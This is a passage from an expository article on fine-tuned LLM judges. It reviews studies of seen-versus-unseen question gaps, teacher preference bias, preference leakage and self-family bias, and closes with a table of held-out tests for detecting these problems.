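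Singh and colleagues also tested judges on new answers to questions from the training data. The judges were usually more accurate on these questions than on unseen ones, by up to 10.2 points, and were less accurate in only one of 18 comparisons. Without fine-tuning, the models' accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points this time, so the gap comes from fine-tuning, not from the unseen questions being harder. The judges had probably learned something about the training questions, perhaps their correct answers.

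Fine-tuning still helped on unseen questions, but less than on seen ones. Mistral 24B, trained on strong answers with SFT and DPO, beat its base model by 43.6 points on seen questions and 33.1 points on unseen ones. A test that reused training questions with fresh answers would have overstated the improvement by about ten points. The gap between seen and unseen questions was usually smallest with SFT alone, which also gave Ministral and Mistral their smallest gains over their base models.

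Someone who repeatedly judges the same questions could use this effect by training on them. For anyone else, it is a reason to split the data by question rather than by answer pair.

### Inherited tastes

A judge that learns from a teacher model can also learn to favour the teacher's own answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on judgements that different teachers had written about the same pairs. They then took OffsetBias pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer and some other model the better one. Accuracy in percent was:

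| Judge | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena votes | RewardBench | GPT-4's answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.1 | 46.2 | 83.5 | 32.2 |
| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 56.5 | 93.1 | 26.9 |
| Taught by Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5 | 56.5 | 91.5 | 36.0 |
| Taught by GPT-4 | 70.0 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 18.2 |

With GPT-4 as the teacher, accuracy rose on all six standard benchmarks, three of which are shown here. But when GPT-4's answer was the worse one, the judge was right only 18.2% of the time, down from 32.2% for the base model. GPT-4 had written these wrong answers to be attractive, so a low score may partly reflect a general preference for polished answers. The comparison between teachers better isolates the teacher's effect, because the judges saw the same pairs and only the judgements differed.

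A fine-tuned judge seems to learn some of its teacher's preferences from the teacher's written reasons. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer, the judge taught by GPT-4 still did five points worse than the one taught by GPT-3.5. In the examples they examined, GPT-4 praised depth and rich detail in its reasons, and the judge learned to do the same while overlooking that an answer was off topic.

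Their remedy adds an assistant model that does not particularly favour the teacher's answers. The assistant helps filter out doubtful labels, then looks for serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's reasons to account for them. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on the last column's pairs rose to 39.1%, and the MT-Bench and Arena scores were slightly higher than with GPT-4's judgements alone. Just using the small Qwen model as the teacher produced most of the gain in accuracy, reaching 36.0%.

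Measuring a judge's agreement with its teacher cannot reveal a preference it inherited from the teacher, because the test counts the shared preference as correct. Suppose a teacher wrote one answer in each of 200 pairs, and people prefer its answer in 100 of them. The teacher picks its own answer in all of those 100 and in 40 of the others. One judge copies the teacher's choices perfectly. Another has no preference for the teacher's answers and agrees with people on 85% of pairs, with errors unrelated to the teacher's.

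| Measure | Copy of the teacher | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the teacher | 100% | 71% |
| Agreement with people | 80% | 85% |
| Correct when the teacher's answer is worse | 60% | 85% |
| Error bias | +40 points | 0 |

The independent judge is better but looks much worse if the teacher supplies the labels. The early Prometheus results are a real example. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.74 for a later version of GPT-4, but this gap is weak evidence of which one judges better.

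The last row is a measure from Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*. For answers from a related model compared with answers from any other, it is

error bias = (wrong picks of the related answer / pairs where the other answer is better) − (wrong picks of the other answer / pairs where the related answer is better)

A judge that errs equally often for and against the related model scores zero. The measure requires human labels, but it distinguishes a judge that unfairly favors the related model from one that correctly rates that model's answers higher because they are usually better.

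### When the answer writer is related too

A judge's preference for its teacher may extend to other models that learned from the same teacher. Li and colleagues trained answer-writing models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had these three teachers judge the trained models' answers. If a student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, its own teacher's figure is 24% above the average of 50%. They average this excess over both teachers and call the result the preference leakage score.

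With Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Every large score involves Gemini, so the effect is not universal, and GPT-4o and Llama may simply prefer similar answers. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were models from older series.

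The judges preferred their own students' answers even though they did no better than guessing when asked to identify them. The answers were distinguishable, though, since a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the preference score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so surface features explain much of the preference. In a separate test with human labels, GPT-4's error bias towards its students was 17.8 points. Changing the prompt did not help, but a correction fitted on separate examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

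These judges were only prompted, so the experiments do not show how large the effect is for fine-tuned ones. But the situation is common, because GPT-4's outputs have been used to train both judges and the models they assess. Removing the teacher model's answers from the judge's training pairs may not be enough to prevent the effect. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), student models picked up a teacher's value preferences even when they were trained on the teacher's outputs only for unrelated tasks, such as multiple-choice knowledge questions.

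A judge's base model can bias it toward answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that untrained judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Comparing one judge's support for different families mostly measures which family writes better. That method made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, when their real preferences were equal. Familiar wording may explain part of the effect, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token for that judge.

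The same approach works for a fine-tuned judge. The judge and its base model evaluate the same answers, and any extra support the judge gives the teacher's family comes from training. If that extra support exceeds what human labels justify, the judge has probably inherited a preference.

### Held-out tests for both models

The five tests below check for these losses. Both models judge every pair in both orders under identical settings, and the labels come from people or checkable solutions. For the last test, a third judge unrelated to the teacher or the base model is a useful control. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) flags a bias only if a related judge differs from such a control in the predicted direction and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

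A few hundred pairs are enough to show a collapse like Prometheus's when choosing between two answers. Reliably detecting a five-point difference between two separate sets, such as seen and unseen questions, takes about 1,600 pairs in each set.

| Test | What both models judge | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| New format | Single answers if training used pairs, or pairs if it used single answers | More unreadable outputs or lower accuracy than the base model |
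| New instruction | Pairs on which two criteria favour different answers, once under each criterion | The verdict stays the same more often than the base model's |
| Newer answers | Old and new models' answers to the same questions | Accuracy falls further than the base model's |
| Unseen questions | New answers to training questions, and answers to questions outside the training data | The lead over the base model shrinks on unseen questions |
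| Answers from unrelated models | Pairs with one answer from the teacher's family, and pairs with none | Error bias towards the teacher's family is higher than the base model's |
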